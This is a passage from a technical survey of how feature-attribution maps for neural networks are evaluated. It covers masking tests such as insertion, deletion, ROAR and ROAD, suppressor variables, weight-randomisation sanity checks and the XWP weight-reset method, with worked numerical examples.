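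Their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), searches for five masks that replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Each mask must leave visible only pixels that the less severe masks also leave visible. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the target class's logit as high as possible, and their average becomes the attribution map. On 3,000 ImageNet validation images per network, it had by far the highest insertion AUC:

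| Method | Insertion AUC, VGG16 | Insertion AUC, ResNet50 | Deletion AUC, VGG16 | Deletion AUC, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.849 | 0.185 | 0.207 |
| FG-VCE (best existing method on insertion) | 0.487 | 0.566 | 0.114 | 0.149 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

To find out which hidden features supported the original prediction, Zhang and McMillan took the last block of the network before the classification layers and switched off its channels on the unmasked image. (A channel is one learned feature detector applied across the picture.) At each step they set to zero the channel whose loss lowered the target probability most, and they stopped when the probability had fallen below half its original value. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off and computed

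ρ = insertion AUC with the channels off / insertion AUC with them on.

ρ is the fraction of a map's score that remains after switching off the channels that mattered most to the original prediction, so it should be low if the score depends on those channels. In the main comparison, EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while all the other methods had values between 0.357 and 0.458. Switching off the same number of random channels left ρ at about 0.995 for every method, so the other maps' loss of score was specific to the channels that mattered most.

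On the convolutional networks, EQO could produce the requested class even from an entirely black image for 92.8% to 100% of classes. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the pattern must have come from the optimised masks.

Deletion did expose a weakness in these maps, because EQO had the worst deletion AUC of all the methods on ImageNet. But a low deletion AUC isn't enough to show that a map is good either. Integrated gradients had the best deletion AUC on both networks and the worst insertion AUC, with zeros as the baseline for both metrics. Its maps are typically scattered dots, and masking them may disturb a network whether or not they mark evidence.

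Zhang and McMillan prevent rerouting with ClipGrad, a filter that discards any part of the gradient that would move a hidden activation further from its value on the original image during optimisation. The strictest version lowered ρ to 0.360 and 0.422 and black-image success to about 0.1%. Its insertion AUCs of 0.512 and 0.590 were still higher than those of any existing method in the comparison. The low insertion scores of ordinary methods therefore don't show that higher scores require rerouting.

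Setting hidden channels to zero, as this test does, can put the network in an internal state it never reaches on real images, so the baseline problem also arises in the hidden layers. Zhang and McMillan concede this, and note that ρ can rank methods but provides no threshold above which a map is unfaithful. On a vision transformer, they masked image patches instead of channels, and the ratio for EQO was 0.453, no worse than for two established methods (0.467 and 0.462). The evidence for rerouting in the transformer comes instead from black images and changed activations.

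The result matters because insertion AUC is becoming a training target. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps with high insertion AUC, and they explicitly assume that the metric measures something desirable. They also test how much small changes to the input alter their maps, how few features they must delete to change the prediction, and whether the maps depend on the model's weights. A map could pass all three tests even if the network computes its output differently on masked images than on the original image.

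### Retraining on the masked data

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue that a fall in accuracy under masking means little unless the network has learned to treat the masks as uninformative. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the masked ones, while a new ResNet-50 trained on masked photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived, and the original network lost accuracy mainly because the masked images were unfamiliar.

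Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks. Hooker and colleagues computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share of pixels with the mean colour and trained a network from scratch on the modified images. Lower accuracy indicates a better map. They masked up to 90% of the pixels and tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three datasets, which required 540 modified datasets and five networks for each. Three basic methods, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combine many noisy estimates by squaring them or taking their variance clearly did better.

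ROAR removes much of the OOD problem, but it no longer tests the network that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Unchanged accuracy is much weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative to that network. In the dataset where x₁ always equals x₂, the map (1, 0) correctly describes the model f = x₁. But once the test removes x₁, a retrained model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct map the worst possible result. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more generally that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not those of a particular model.

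Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data illustrates this. They generated 16 features that shared a common source of noise, but only four carried information about the label. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, masking these features quickly lowered a linear model's accuracy, which Hooker and colleagues count as a failure of the test. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held until they began masking the informative features. But a least-squares model generally gives the uninformative features nonzero weights, because it can use them to cancel the shared noise. Masking them disrupts that cancellation, so the drop without retraining reflects the original model's use of those features. ROAR's result is therefore correct about which features carry information about the label but wrong about which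 features the model used.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the label says whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test masks it. The retrained network can then infer the label from the position of the masked area, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

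They make this precise with mutual information, written I. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information about the class in the mask alone, and the last term offsets it to the extent that the image leaves the mask uncertain. If the mask is visible in the image, as a block of constant colour usually is, the last term is zero and all the information in the mask counts against the map.

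Remove-and-debias (ROAD) makes the mask hard to detect by filling each masked pixel with a value interpolated from its neighbours plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that with this filling, the results depended much less on whether they masked the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that skipping the retraining did not change the results significantly, so ROAD omits it, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

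ROAD in this form tests the original network, so the objection to ROAR doesn't apply, but its scores again depend on how that network responds to interpolated patches. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the interpolation relies on properties of images and can't be used for other data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD give blurry maps better scores, and that smoothing a map after computing it improves its score. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so some differences between methods on these tests must reflect only how smooth their maps are.

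### Keeping features instead of removing them

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, give another reason why popular methods do poorly under ROAR. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores and keeps those with large negative scores, which often lie on the object itself. Suppose a patch of a kite raises the logit for "kite" by 1 and the logit for a similar bird by 2. The patch lowers the probability of "kite" and gets a negative score, but a network retrained without the highest-scoring features can still use it to recognise the bird.

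Their alternative is to keep the top-ranked features, mask the rest and retrain, counting high accuracy as good. Instead of retraining fully, they also briefly adjust the original network's last layer, using a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the epochs, which is about 100 times faster. Because the earlier layers don't change, the test stays closer to the network being examined, although those layers may still respond oddly to masked images.

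On three small image datasets with 90% of the features removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking under ROAR. Integrated gradients came first every time when the test kept the top-ranked features instead, but it did not do as well on every network. In a larger comparison on ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the most relevant features. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet50 but only 3.31 on Swin-T, a transformer, while a version averaged over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both.

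Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to do well, on the theoretical ground that it uses an explicit baseline, so they take its success on the small datasets as a sign that their tests work. However, their tests use the same baseline for masking, and the linear case shows that a matching baseline can by itself make a method optimal. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for the new tests, although the argument about negative scores doesn't depend on it.

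### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, also tests the numbers. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets it out, one subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the change in output with the change that the scores φ predict:

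infidelity = average of (Σ_i φ_i·I_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

Here φ_i is a score per unit of input, so occlusion's scores on the example network, 1.0 and 0.1, are divided by the feature values, 1 and 0.5, to give 1.0 and 0.2. If every perturbation sets a single feature to 0, the infidelity is 0 because the test repeats the calculation that produced the scores. If the perturbation removes features 1 and 2 together, the predicted fall is 1.1 but the output falls by 0.9, so the squared error is 0.04. The choice of perturbations therefore affects infidelity much as the choice of baseline affects deletion.

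Tests for language models that use attribution scores directly can favor a method just because its scores are higher. One such test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then checks whether the model's next-word probabilities stay close to those for the full text. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with higher scores keeps more words, which can be enough to improve its result. If one method scores two words 0.81 and 0.25 and another scores them 0.9 and 0.5, the first keeps 1.06 words on average and the second keeps 1.4, although both rank the words in the same order.

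Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For a share of 0.7, the first method's scores need the power ½, which turns them into 0.9 and 0.5, and the two methods tie. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at finding words that suffice for the prediction once this correction was applied. The correction equalises how much text remains, but the test still removes a word by setting its internal representation to zero, which Hase and colleagues had found especially disruptive to BERT.

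*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the out-of-distribution (OOD) objection into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. For masking, training must have included masked inputs, so an image classifier trained only on complete photographs fails the condition, however well its attribution maps score on deletion, insertion or average drop.

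## Tests with a known signal or randomised weights

Researchers can test an attribution map without masking the input in two ways. They can build a dataset in which they know where the evidence is and check whether the map marks it, or they can randomise the network's weights and check whether the map changes.

Testing against known evidence requires deciding what a correct map should mark. It could mark the signal, which is the part of the input that carries information about the target (the quantity the model learns to predict), or it could mark the features whose values affect the model's output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats these as separate definitions of importance and notes that people often assume an important feature must be related to the target. However, even a linear model with two features can use one that is unrelated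 to the target.

### A feature that helps without carrying information

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels that record brain activity. The first picks up a signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

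If s and d are independent, x₂ alone contains no information about s. But subtracting it from x₁ removes the disturbance d, so the model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions without being informative by itself, is called a suppressor variable.

When s = 1 and d = 2, occlusion with baseline 0 gives these scores:

| Masked feature | Input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
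| none | (3, 2) | 1 | |
| 1 | (0, 2) | −2 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 3 | −2 |

The suppressor's score is two-thirds the size of the informative feature's. The baseline is 0, so added bias is not the cause. The scores also grow with the disturbance d. If d rises to 10, they become 11 and −10, although the output is still 1.

A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from the same paper, the two classes differ only in the first channel. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label, compared with 0.04 for the second. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Keeping only the features with the largest weights would therefore not remove the suppressor.

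Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues point out in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. If the second channel recorded d at half strength, the model would need the weights 1 and −2. At double strength, it would need 1 and −0.5. The signal is in the same place each time, so we cannot locate it from the weights alone.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. In photographs, lighting and weather could be suppressors in the same way.

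### Which methods give the suppressor a score

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do on a similar dataset. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Feature 1 is the label plus noise, and feature 2 is only noise. The two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier weights the features in the ratio

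w₂/w₁ = −c·σ₁/σ₂,

so it uses feature 2 whenever the noises are correlated. In that case, the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both the interventional and conditional forms of SHAP generally give feature 2 a nonzero score. Occlusion agrees with integrated gradients on a linear model, so the result covers it too.

Masking-based tests have the same problem. In one illustration, Wilming and colleagues use noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. With these values, the classifier is right 96.9% of the time. Setting feature 2 to 0 lowers this to 86.8%, so a map that marks feature 2 looks faithful, although feature 2 alone predicts the label no better than chance. The map would still look faithful after retraining without feature 2, because 86.8% is the best any classifier can do with feature 1 alone. Hooker and colleagues' retrained models did not need such features, probably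 because they could cancel the shared noise using only the four informative ones.

Conditional removal, which draws plausible replacement values, does not solve the problem either. In the heartbeat example, suppose s is −1 or 1 with equal probability and d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If we know only that x₁ = 3, the expected output is 0.64, because a high reading makes s = 1 more likely. Learning that x₂ = 2 then raises it to 1, an increase of 0.36. Learning x₂ first does not change the expected output, so the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0.36 and 0, or 0.18.

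*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains this as collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, here x₁, which depends on both s and d. s and d are independent, but they become related once we know x₁. For example, if x₁ is 3 and d is 2, then s must be 1.

Methods that score each feature by its own relation to the output can avoid crediting the suppressor. The Pattern method of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues uses the feature's covariance with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, this covariance is the variance of s for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Wilming and colleagues show that their suppressor also gets a score of 0 from Pattern and from FIRM, which measures how much the expected output varies with the feature's value.

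But like DFAX, Pattern scores features one at a time, so it misses those that matter only together. When a classifier reports whether two yes-or-no features are the same or different, Pattern gives both features a score of 0. *cc-Shapley* therefore calls for knowledge of the causal structure. In the "same or different" task, the two features jointly determine the target, whereas in the heartbeat example, the target and the suppressor both influence a third variable.

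### Does the model use the suppressor?

A defender of occlusion can reply that a score of −2 is faithful because the model does use x₂. If the second channel fails and reads 0, the output will jump from 1 to 3, which is the change the score measures. A developer deciding which inputs to drop also needs to know that the model depends on x₂.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that finding the features a model uses can be a legitimate aim, but they question what "using a feature" means. If the heartbeat grows stronger and d rises from 2 to 5, both channels change and the input becomes (6, 5), but the output stays at 1. The weight on x₂ makes the model insensitive to the heartbeat, even though changing x₂ alone would change the output.

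The reply therefore justifies the score, but not what readers usually infer from it. A nonzero score for sex or race in a hiring model may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence on other features. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues require any method used for such inferences to have the statistical association property, which means that it marks a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this property necessary but not sufficient. A method could have it and still mark as important a feature that is associated with the target but that the model ignores, so the property is not a test of faithfulness.

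A third definition of importance is how well a feature predicts the model's output. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) fits a sum of one learned function per feature to a model's recorded outputs, and uses each function's value as the feature's score. It hides random features during fitting so that the sum also works with partial information. The method doesn't need to run the model on altered inputs. In a constructed case reported in the paper, it was the only method that gave no importance to an unpredictive feature.

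It would still give the suppressor a nonzero score in the heartbeat example. With linear functions, the distributions above and each feature hidden half the time, the best coefficients are 0.25 and −0.125, so the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. Although x₂ alone does not predict the output, it improves the prediction whenever x₁ is also visible.

### Separating signal from disturbance inside a network

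Kindermans and colleagues extended Pattern to deep networks. They call a neuron's weights w its filter, which extracts the output, and distinguish the filter from the pattern a, the direction in which the input varies with that output. For a linear neuron with output y,

a = cov(x, y) / var(y).

Their method PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. Two linear models show why the product is useful. One is the heartbeat model. The other is f = x₁ on the earlier dataset in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal:

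| Model | Weights | Pattern | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is a suppressor | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| x₁, where x₂ is an unused copy | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

On a linear model, the product of weight and pattern is nonzero only for a feature that has a nonzero weight and is itself related to the output. The product therefore excludes both the suppressor, which gets credit from the weights alone, and the unused copy, which gets credit from the pattern alone.

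Kindermans and colleagues estimate two patterns for each neuron in a deep network, one for inputs that activate its ReLU and one for inputs that do not. They then pass the output score backwards, replacing the weights with the products of weights and patterns. Estimating the patterns for the image classifier VGG-16 took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then takes about as much computation as a gradient.

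To test the patterns, Kindermans and colleagues subtracted each neuron's estimated signal from its input and measured how well a linear combination of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. In the higher layers, estimates based on the weights did barely better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. This test favours the learned patterns because the researchers derived them from the same criterion.

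They also replaced 9×9-pixel patches with the mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The class probability fell fastest when the two-pattern version ranked the patches. The version with one pattern per neuron, which is already correct for the heartbeat example, did worse than every alternative except a random order. The suppressor problem also affects this test, so it is weak evidence that either version separates signal from disturbance in a deep network.

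### Planting the evidence

Researchers who generate the data themselves know where the signal is. They choose a region of the input, let the label determine what appears there, and generate the rest independently of the label. They then train a model and check how well its attribution maps match that region.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues simulated data with a known signal on an 8×8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left, and a disturbance in the upper left and upper right. The upper right contained the disturbance but no signal, so its channels could act as suppressors for the upper left. The data were 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% other noise. Haufe and colleagues scored each method by the correlation between its weights and the true signal pattern, over 100 datasets of 1,000 samples.

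Overlap scores are an alternative. One such score is the share of the top k features that fall inside the region, where k is the number of features the region contains. If the region has 8 of 64 features and 6 of the top 8 lie inside it, the overlap is 0.75, while a random ranking would score 0.125 on average. Another is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen feature inside the region ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5.

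The two-feature data of Wilming and colleagues can serve as a minimal benchmark. With the variances and correlation used above, the classifier's weights are 0.703 and −0.711. Ranking the features by gradient size puts the suppressor first, so the overlap with the one-feature signal is 0. Ranking them by Pattern puts the informative feature first, so the overlap is 1.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduced image datasets for one linear and three nonlinear classification problems. Popular attribution methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using any model. The methods assigned importance to features with no statistical relationship to the target.

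Newer benchmarks use more realistic data. The April 2026 version of *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes brain scans with artificial lesions, which researchers used to study how pre-training affects explanations, and a gender-balanced text dataset for gender classification. In a controlled study it also describes, attribution methods favoured visually striking image features, even ones absent from the training data. The newer methods PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend Pattern to nonlinear models and have improved results on nonlinear benchmarks. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues caution that benchmarks with a known signal can expose a method's failures but only partly validate it, because no benchmark covers every real situation.

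Researchers often use a segmentation mask, an outline of the labelled object in an ordinary photograph, as if it were a planted region. This is valid only if the background is uninformative. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a faithful map overlaps poorly with the dog's outline. A map that always marked the most prominent object would score well, regardless of what the classifier used.

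A network may use the background even when the background alone carries no information about the label. For example, it might compare the brightness of an object with that of its surroundings to correct for the lighting. The surroundings would then be suppressors, and a map of the features the network uses should include them. A network may also use only part of the planted region. If every pixel in the region reveals the label, the network may use only a few, so a faithful map need not cover the whole region.

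Human annotations have a similar limitation, because a model may rely on passages other than the ones people mark as important. Rawal and colleagues measured how well attributions for a language model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals agreed with such annotations. Their method had an AUROC, weighted by passage length, of 0.77, against 0.74 for SHAP, 0.65 for integrated gradients, 0.62 for LIME and 0.47 for random scores.

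### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the correct map. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights with random numbers and computed the map again. If the map hardly changes, it does not depend on what the network learned and so cannot explain what the network learned.

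In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", Adebayo et al. randomised the weights of the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input layer, and compared the attribution maps after each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The plain gradient's map changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through each ReLU, gave nearly the same map throughout.

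For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, but it stayed high when they ignored the scores' signs. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks. This happens because the method approximately multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's structure appears in the scores whatever the weights are.

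Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion, but it should behave similarly with a black baseline on images of handwritten digits. Every black pixel scores 0 under any weights, so only the strokes can have nonzero scores. A random network would still produce a map in the shape of the digit, which a person could mistake for an explanation. The signs and relative sizes of the scores would distinguish this map from a trained network's.

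"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a second check, which used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in the image, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector. A convolutional network with random weights can produce such maps because its ReLUs respond in the same way across a uniform area and differently at an edge.

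The outcome of a weight-randomisation check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. If an image contains only one object, the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, so their similarity is weaker evidence against the method. Failing the check shows that a method is insensitive to the weights in the cases tested, but it may be sensitive to them on other datasets.

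Many methods pass the randomised-weights check, so it is of limited use for choosing between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, in its image tests, randomising the weights changed the output of every method that leaves the gradient unmodified. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed when all the weights were random.

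Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights. In the heartbeat example, replacing the weights 1 and −1 with random values of 0.3 and 0.8 changes the occlusion scores from 3 and −2 to 0.9 and 1.6. Occlusion therefore passes, although it gives a nonzero score to a feature that carries no information about the target. A method that computed every score correctly but assigned it to the neighbouring pixel would also pass.

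## Replacing a feature's weights with their untrained values

Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights to test attribution maps, but a similar change can also produce a map. In *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026) leave the input unchanged and reset some of the first-layer weights to their values before training. Their XWP method resets the weights of the feature it scores, while XWP^c resets the weights of all the other features.

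Both methods need a fully connected network, in which every input feature has its own weight to every unit of the first hidden layer. The network in the paper has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28×28 image, hidden layers of 400 and 100 units, and ten outputs. Each pixel therefore has 400 of the 313,600 first-layer weights. To score one pixel, XWP resets its 400 weights and XWP^c resets the other 313,200.

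### A blank that comes from the model

Occlusion requires someone to choose a baseline. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou instead replace a feature's weights with their values from before training. These values are random and contain no information about the data, so the untrained state can serve as what they call a "blank spot".

The design is based on the patterns that training leaves in the weights. Each first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be shown as an image the same size as the input. This image is noise before training and shows interpretable patterns afterwards. The paper plots these patterns on a scale from about −0.15 to 0.15. Resetting one pixel's weights to their untrained values removes that pixel's part of every unit's pattern.

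Resetting the weights is meant to reduce both added bias and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It leaves the image unchanged, so the network receives an input like those it was trained on, with no black square. But the later layers receive only the first layer's outputs, and resetting weights changes those just as masking a pixel does. Whether the reset removes both problems therefore depends on how it affects the hidden units.

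### The two formulas

Let W_i be the list of first-layer weights from feature i, W°_i the same list before training, and f_k(x; W) the network's output for class k. All the layers above the first keep their trained weights throughout. The XWP score of feature i is

XWP_i = Σ_k s_k · [f_k(x; W) − f_k(x; W with W_i set to W°_i)],

where the sum runs over the classes. The sign factor s_k is 1 for the target class and −1 for every other class. A feature therefore gains credit if resetting its weights lowers the target's output, and also if the reset raises the output of a competing class.

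The formula for XWP^c, as the paper prints it, has the same form but resets the complementary set of weights:

XWP^c_i = Σ_k s_k · [f_k(x; W) − f_k(x; W with W_j set to W°_j for every j ≠ i)].

XWP measures how much the output depends on what the network learned about feature i, given everything it learned about the other features. XWP^c measures how much the output drops when the network keeps only what it learned about feature i.

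The sign factor looks as if it adds information about the competing classes, but it adds none when the outputs are softmax probabilities, which always sum to 1. Let p_t be the target's probability before the reset and p′_t its probability afterwards. Whatever the target loses, the other classes gain between them, so their differences sum to −(p_t − p′_t). The sign factor turns this into a plus, and

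XWP_i = (p_t − p′_t) + (p_t − p′_t) = 2·(p_t − p′_t).

Suppose a reset changes three probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), with the first class as the target. The signed differences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and their sum of 0.6 is twice the target's drop of 0.3. The formula ranks the features in the same order as the drop in the target's probability alone would, so the sign factor can't affect deletion AUC or average drop, which depend only on the ranking.

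Applying the factor to logits would distort the score. If a reset lowered all ten logits by 1, the probabilities would not change, but the signed sum would be 1 − 9 = −8.

### How XWP relates to occlusion

The paper does not derive the relation between XWP and occlusion, but it follows from the formula in a few lines. On the input x, the sums that the first-layer units form are

z = c + Σ_j x_j·W_j,

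where c holds the units' added constants. Resetting the weights of feature i changes only one term, so the new sums are

z + x_i·(W°_i − W_i).

Occluding feature i with a baseline of 0 removes the term x_i·W_i from the hidden sums z, leaving z − x_i·W_i. XWP produces the same sums plus x_i·W°_i, the feature's value times its initial weights. The layers above the first are the same in both methods.

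If x_i = 0, the shift is 0 and so is the XWP score, whatever the initial weights were. On white digits with a black background, XWP therefore misses the importance of black pixels, as a black baseline does.

If the initial weights were all 0, XWP and zero-baseline occlusion would be the same method. But networks normally start from small random weights, partly because hidden units that start out identical tend to learn the same thing. XWP is then zero-baseline occlusion with a small random disturbance in the hidden units' weighted sums, and the disturbance grows with the pixel's brightness.

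How small the random term is depends on the initialisation scheme, which the paper does not give. Two common schemes for a layer of this size draw the weights uniformly from ranges of about ±0.036 and ±0.071. The random term would be noticeable next to trained weights on a scale of ±0.15, but it would usually not dominate. XWP maps on such a network would probably look much like maps from occlusion with black, but with some noise on the bright pixels.

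### XWP on the example network

The example network's trained weights to units 1 and 2 are (0.8, −0.2) for feature 1, (0.4, 0.6) for feature 2 and (−1.0, 0.5) for feature 3. Suppose its initial weights were (0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05). The input is again (1, 0.5, 0). Resetting feature 1 makes the sum in unit 1 equal to 0.1·1 + 0.4·0.5 = 0.3 and the sum in unit 2 equal to −0.1·1 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.2. The network has a single output, so no sign factor is necessary:

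| Weights reset | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Output after ReLU | XWP score | Occlusion score, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | | |
| feature 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| feature 2 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| feature 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

XWP ranks the features in the same order as occlusion, and the gaps between the two columns come from the random term. If the signs of all the initial weights are reversed and the trained weights stay the same, XWP gives 1.2, 0.05 and 0. Averaging the two cases gives 1.0, 0.1 and 0, exactly the occlusion scores. They match exactly because no hidden unit crosses its ReLU's cut-off in either case. In general, the random term would cancel only approximately.

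By the earlier formula for added bias, feature 1's score is the sum of 1.0, which zero-baseline occlusion gives, and −0.2 from the untrained weights that replaced the trained ones. XWP therefore adds a bias of its own, if a value of 0 means that the feature is absent. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou could object to that assumption, since to them absence means that the network has learned nothing about the feature. The objection is fair, but it only justifies including the random term in the definition and doesn't show that the term is harmless.

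XWP scores also depend on how the data represent a feature. Users don't choose a baseline, but the value that enters the network as 0 largely acts as one. For example, feature 3 could enter the network as x₃′ = 1 − x₃, so that its value is 1 instead of 0. With weights (1.0, −0.5) for x₃′ and constants of −1.0 and 0.5 added to the two units, the network computes the same function as before. But resetting the two weights to (0.05, 0.05) makes the sums 0.05 and 0.65, so the output falls from 0.9 to −0.6 and feature 3 scores 1.5, the same score that occlusion gave it with baseline 1.

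A baseline of 0 looks natural for images with a black background because the usual encoding represents black as 0. Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou acknowledge that their simple datasets make choosing a baseline less of a problem. The problem would return with photographs in which 0 stands for a brownish grey.

### Hidden states and the inputs that could produce them

An unchanged input doesn't guarantee a familiar hidden state. One can ask whether some other input, passed through the trained weights, would give the same hidden sums as the reset does. Such an input x + δ has to satisfy

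Σ_j δ_j·W_j = x_i·(W°_i − W_i).

For the paper's network, this is a system of 400 equations (one per hidden unit) in 784 unknowns (one per pixel). The system has infinitely many solutions as long as no unit's weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. Each XWP score on that network therefore equals the effect of some change to the input.

In the example network, the input (0.18, 0.39, 0) gives the sums 0.3 and 0.2 to two decimal places, the same as resetting feature 1's weights. Occlusion would have used the input (0, 0.5, 0). The reset therefore has the same effect as reducing feature 1 most of the way to zero and feature 2 a little, although it changes only feature 1's weights.

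That input is unremarkable, but the equations don't require a solution to have pixel values between black and white, or to look like an image. If every solution is far from the training images, the network's response to the reset is as arbitrary as its response to an out-of-distribution input, and the weight perturbation has only moved the problem into the hidden layer.

If a network has fewer inputs than hidden units, generally no input can produce the hidden state that XWP creates. For example, with 30 patient measurements and the same 400 hidden units, such an input would have to satisfy 400 equations in 30 unknowns. Zero-baseline occlusion always creates a hidden state that some input produces, though that input may be strange.

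For a single pixel out of 784, the shift is small under either method, and the hidden state probably stays close to normal. One could test this by measuring its distance to the hidden states of training images, much as Picard and colleagues did for masked photographs.

### Removing only what training added

XWP has an advantage over zero-baseline occlusion because it removes exactly the part of the feature's contribution that training added. The trained weights are W_i = W°_i + Δ_i, where Δ_i is the total change during training, so resetting them to W°_i shifts the hidden sums by −x_i·Δ_i.

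If a corner pixel is black in every digit image used for training, its value is always 0, so gradient descent never moves its weights from their random starting values. When a new image has a white speck in that corner, occlusion gives the speck a score that depends on those random values. XWP gives it a score of 0 because training didn't change the pixel's weights.

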